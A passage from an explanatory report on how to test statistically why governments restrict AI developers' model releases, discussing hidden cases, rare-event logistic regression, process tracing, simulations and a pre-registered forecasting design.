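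Officials may also start an investigation and then drop it. A letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026) describes a Commerce investigation into Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company suspected of smuggling Nvidia chips. The case was reportedly altered and transferred to the Justice Department after Nvidia's representatives had been in touch with Commerce officials. If the reports are right, a researcher who relied on official announcements would not have known that the inquiry had begun or changed. Records from other countries do little to fill such gaps. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and near misses.

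Missing cases distort the evidence more when the developers that hide them differ from those that don't. Suppose the Bureau of Industry and Security sends ten letters to developers that publish a lot about safety and ten to developers that publish little. The open developers reveal eight of theirs and the secretive ones reveal two. In the public record, openness would then appear to make a letter four times as likely, although the Bureau treated both groups alike. This is a serious problem for the claim about safety records, because a company that writes long system cards probably also announces its letters.

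The same problem arises in epidemiology. *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data* (King and Zeng, 2001) gives the example of comparing a hospital's liver-cancer patients with a random sample of Americans who don't have the disease. The patients also differ in having sought medical care and found the right specialist, so the comparison mixes the causes of cancer with the causes of diagnosis. One remedy is to compare them with people who took the same test and were healthy. The equivalent here would be to compare developers that received letters with developers that would certainly have announced a letter if they had received one, which leaves even fewer companies.

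Models that developers delay or never release also distort the record. When OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, it removed the chance that officials would restrict that model, and a list of releases would not include it. If careful developers cancel their riskiest models, they will face fewer interventions per release, and their safety work would deserve credit for this. But if a developer holds a model back because an official quietly suggested it, the list omits an intervention.

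### Counting, scoring and changing rules

Thirty releases are rarely 30 independent pieces of evidence. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shared an underlying model and were covered by a single letter, and OpenAI released GPT-5.6 as three models after one request. Counting each model separately would record these two decisions as five restricted releases. If 30 releases come in families of three, and outcomes within a family have a correlation of 0.9, the standard correction gives 30 ÷ (1 + 2 × 0.9), or about 11 independent releases. A record with no interventions would then be compatible with a true intervention rate of up to about 24%.

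Safety scores also change after the event they are meant to predict. xAI's July grade partly reflected the Grok scandal, and Anthropic's next grades may reflect its conduct in June. A fair test must therefore use the scores as they stood before the release.

Base rates, meaning how often an event has happened in comparable past cases, help only while officials behave as they used to. Within 18 months the government went from a public rule on model weights to a private letter about a hosted model. S&P Global (2026), citing the Center for Strategic and International Studies, reports that as of July the Bureau had added nobody to its export blacklist since October 2025, the longest gap since 2008. A forecast based on earlier listings would have predicted many that never came and missed the new use of the letters.

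Developers also respond to what they think officials will do. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau, told a House committee in July that companies now know it has "tools at our disposal" for restricting models whose developers ignore the executive order's voluntary path. If every developer follows that path, there will be no more orders, and a sound theory of who receives them will appear to fail. A published prediction could have the same effect. If companies came to believe that long system cards lead to letters, some would shorten their cards, and a real relationship between card length and letters might vanish from the data.

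### What regression can do with one event

Researchers who have many cases and a yes-or-no outcome usually use logistic regression. It fits an S-shaped curve that relates a predictor, such as a safety grade, to the chance of an event. The fitted curve is the one that makes the observed outcomes most probable.

This procedure breaks down when the predictor separates the cases perfectly. Anthropic scored 2.66 on the Future of Life Institute's scale, and the next developer, OpenAI, scored 2.28. If the curve's midpoint is halfway between those scores and only the June order counts as an event, a slope of 10 gives the observed outcomes for the same six developers a probability of about 75%, a slope of 20 gives 96%, and a slope of 50 gives more than 99.9%. A steeper curve always fits better, so there is no best curve. The software either stops with an error or reports a very large effect with an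 even larger margin of error. The same would happen with any other measure on which Anthropic alone had the highest or lowest score.

In 1993 the statistician David Firth developed a correction that penalises extreme curves while the computer fits the model. King and Zeng note that it produces an estimate even when a predictor separates the cases perfectly. Allison, in *Logistic Regression for Rare Events*, thinks a case could be made for always using this kind of penalty, since it takes almost no extra computing time.

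Firth's method still leaves the answer very uncertain. For a yes-or-no predictor, such as whether a developer ranks first on safety, it amounts to adding half a case to each combination of predictor and outcome. The top-ranked developer then counts as 1.5 restricted cases and 0.5 unrestricted ones, and the other five developers as 0.5 and 5.5. The estimated risk of restriction is 75% for the leader and 8% for the rest, so the leader's odds are 33 times as high. But the approximate 95% interval for that ratio runs from about 0.4 to 2,500, which includes both no effect and an implausibly large one. The method also gives a ratio of 33 when the predictor is capability, the share sale or alphabetical order.

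King and Zeng were concerned with a different problem, which is that ordinary logistic regression makes rare events look even rarer than they are. For a simplified case with average event probability p and n observations, they give the approximate error in the curve's baseline, measured in log odds, as:

(p − 0.5) ÷ [n × p × (1 − p)]

For one event in 30 releases, the error is −0.48, which makes the estimated odds about 38% too low. The error depends far more on the number of events than on their rarity. In the paper's data on wars, which contained 1,042 events among 303,814 pairs of countries, it would be only about −0.0005.

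Their correction subtracts the estimated error from the ordinary estimate. Perfect separation leaves no ordinary estimate to correct, so Firth's method has the advantage in that case. Neither method can distinguish the effects of two predictors that always point to the same company.

Their advice on collecting data is more useful for AI policy. Events carry more information than non-events, so a researcher can study every event and only a small sample of non-events, often no more than two to five for each event. In studies of war, this could save as much as 99% of the variable cost of collecting data. Someone studying AI interventions could therefore examine perhaps ten events and 40 quiet releases in detail, including what officials knew about each, instead of collecting crude scores for hundreds. But to convert the results into actual risks, the researcher needs to know the true share of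 releases that led to an intervention, which is hidden when the government intervenes by secret letter.

### Tracing a single decision through its records

Process tracing examines one case in detail, so it can be used despite the shortage of cases. An investigator reconstructs the decision from dated records and asks which explanation would make each record most likely. This can show why officials acted on 12 June, but not how often they would act for the same reason.

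Six days after the order, two Democrats and two Republicans in Congress asked Lutnick for essentially the records a fair test needs. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), they ask when any part of the government first raised concerns with Anthropic and through what channel, and whether officials requested a pause before issuing the order. They also ask for the technical evaluations behind it, the names of those who took part, and the results of testing other developers' models against the same standard.

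| Record | What it could settle |
|---|---|
| Dated drafts of Lutnick's letter | A draft from before 11 June would show that Amazon's report did not start the process. A draft from before the first call with Amodei would make his response a less likely cause. |
| CAISI and NSA test results | A comparison of Fable 5 with GPT-5.5, finished before the letter, would support the capability explanation. |
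| Briefing papers for Lutnick and Bessent | Passages from Anthropic's system card or Amodei's essays would be good evidence that safety documentation influenced the decision. |
| Officials' messages that week | Remarks about the lawsuit or the share sale would support a political explanation. |
| Correspondence about the launch | An email could confirm or refute the claim, made to the Miami Herald by a person close to Anthropic, that the government approved the release. |

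The administration's accounts show why such records matter. In June a senior official told Fox Business that Anthropic's reaction to the concerns had led to the controls. In July Kessler told the House committee that the letter "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. He neither confirmed nor denied that Amazon's chief executive had raised the matter, according to S&P Global. Asked whether the Bureau had done its own analysis, he said assessments were CAISI's job. Both accounts may be true, because a risk assessment could have worried officials and Anthropic's reaction could have made them impatient. But if no assessment of Fable 5's risks existed when the letter went out, Kessler's account would be doubtful. He also said the letter had no interagency review and needed none, so the Defense, State and Energy departments may hold fewer records about it than they would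 for an ordinary licence.

Finding a revealing record should change someone's estimate much more than failing to find one. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that officials wanted leverage from the share sale. If they did, there might be a 30% chance that a surviving message mentions it, compared with 2% if they did not. Finding such a message would raise the probability of that motive to 79%. A complete search that found nothing would lower it only to about 15%, because officials with an improper motive often avoid writing it down.

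Legion's lawsuit might have forced some of these papers into the open. Thubron reports in *A legal tech startup is suing the US government* that the company said every day without Fable 5 eroded its ability to survive. It therefore had little reason to continue the suit once the model was back. Even a good record may leave room for disagreement. In the Pentagon dispute, judges had internal memos and emails, but one court found retaliation while another, ruling on the second designation, accepted the Pentagon's security concerns, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD*.

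### Simulations with an artificial regulator

A simulation can produce as many interventions as a researcher wants. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulates a market with six AI developers, a regulator, an evaluator that publishes test scores, a media outlet, four kinds of funder and 51 groups of customers. Each run lasts 40 rounds of one month each. Language models can play the developers, funders and regulator, while fixed rules determine test scores, accidents and customers' choices. The regulator sees public scores, incidents and news coverage, but never the developers' true capabilities, and it responds with increasingly severe measures.

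In one run of the simulation, the leading developer lost 36 percentage points of market share in a single month because of a critical incident, and the regulator ordered an audit of it five months later. A researcher could rerun this kind of sequence many times while changing one thing, which nobody can do with the events of June 2026. For example, the researcher could give two developers identical models, make one publish far more about its risks, and count how often the regulator acts against each. This would separate the effects of capability and documentation, which rise together in the real data.

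The result would describe only the artificial regulator, which will respond to incidents if its designers tell it to. Dave and colleagues used their simulation to study secret test questions, not the causes of intervention, and they write that it "predicts no real market". They also cite reviews which found that language models playing people tend towards an average persona and vary less than real people do. This is a particular weakness here because a simulated Lutnick would probably behave more consistently than the real one, and the leading explanations of the June order include a personal quarrel, a tense phone call and possibly a chance remark.

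A more modest use of simulation does not require a realistic regulator. A researcher could generate thousands of artificial histories in which capability alone causes interventions, then run the planned analysis on each. If the analysis finds an effect of documentation in a third of them, its false positive rate is too high for use on real data.

### A test to fix before the next event

A fair test needs definitions that are settled before anyone knows which developer will next face government intervention. The following design would avoid most of the problems above.

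1. Unit. Count one family of models built on the same underlying system as one case, under one government. Start the clock when the developer first announces the family or shows it to officials, and stop it 90 days after public release or on cancellation. Keep cancelled models in the data as a separate outcome.
2. Outcome. Record the most severe step on the six-step scale from informal request to shutdown, with "no known action" below it. Record separately what the government ordered and what happened to users. Two people should do this independently from descriptions that omit the company's name and safety scores.
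3. Predictors. Use only safety scores that someone published before the clock started. Do the same for cyber capability, both as a rank and as a distance from a stated threshold. Add the days to the nearest launch or share sale, open lawsuits against the government, and a record of how quickly the developer dealt with earlier flaws.
4. Forecasts. Turn each predictor into a probability for every case, using a formula written down in advance. Lodge the probabilities, sealed, with a third party so that developers and officials cannot react to them.
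5. Comparison. Score every predictor against a forecast that gives each case the base rate, and publish the failures along with the successes.

The choice of scoring rule matters more than usual because interventions are so rare. With 30 cases and one intervention, a forecaster who said 0% every time would get an average Brier score of 0.033, and one who said 3.3%, the base rate, every time would get 0.032. These scores are nearly the same, although the first forecaster called the event impossible. The logarithmic score separates the two more clearly. It penalizes a forecaster by the negative logarithm of the probability given to what happened, so the first forecaster gets an infinite penalty and the second gets a total of 4.4. A predictor that had given the restricted model 30% and the others 2% would get 1.8. Since a single mistaken zero would ruin an otherwise good predictor's score, the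 formula should never go below, say, 0.5%.

A weaker effect takes more events to detect. The figures below show how many events are needed for an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the usual 5% significance level, assuming half of all cases come from developers with thorough safety documentation.

| True effect of thorough documentation on risk | Events needed | Cases needed at one event per 30 |
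|---|---|---|
| Doubles it | About 70 | 2,100 |
| Quadruples it | About 20 | 600 |
| Multiplies it by ten | About 9 | 270 |

These figures are optimistic. Testing ten predictors at once, with a suitably stricter standard, raises the number of events needed in the middle row from 20 to about 34. A correlation of 0.9 between documentation and capability would raise it more, to about 100, because separating their effects takes roughly five times as many events. With 30 cases and one event a year, even 20 events would take two decades, and there is little reason to assume that officials in 2046 will think like those in 2026.

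Counting milder interventions would produce data faster. If requests, staged releases and investigations bring the total to six a year, 20 events would take a little over three years. But requests would make up most of the data, so a test that lumps all interventions together would mostly show what leads to a request. The ordered scale helps somewhat, since researchers can analyse the severe steps separately and state that they have few of them.

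Choosing informative cases is more practical than waiting for a large number. The most useful case would be a model with cyber abilities at the level of Mythos 5 from a developer that publishes little about safety. If officials limited it as they limited GPT-5.6, that would favor the capability explanation over the documentation hypothesis. Leaving it alone would weaken the capability explanation. xAI would fit, but Elon Musk's influence with the administration could explain lenient treatment just as well. A developer that also publishes little but has no particular allies or opponents in Washington would be a better test, if one ever builds such a model.
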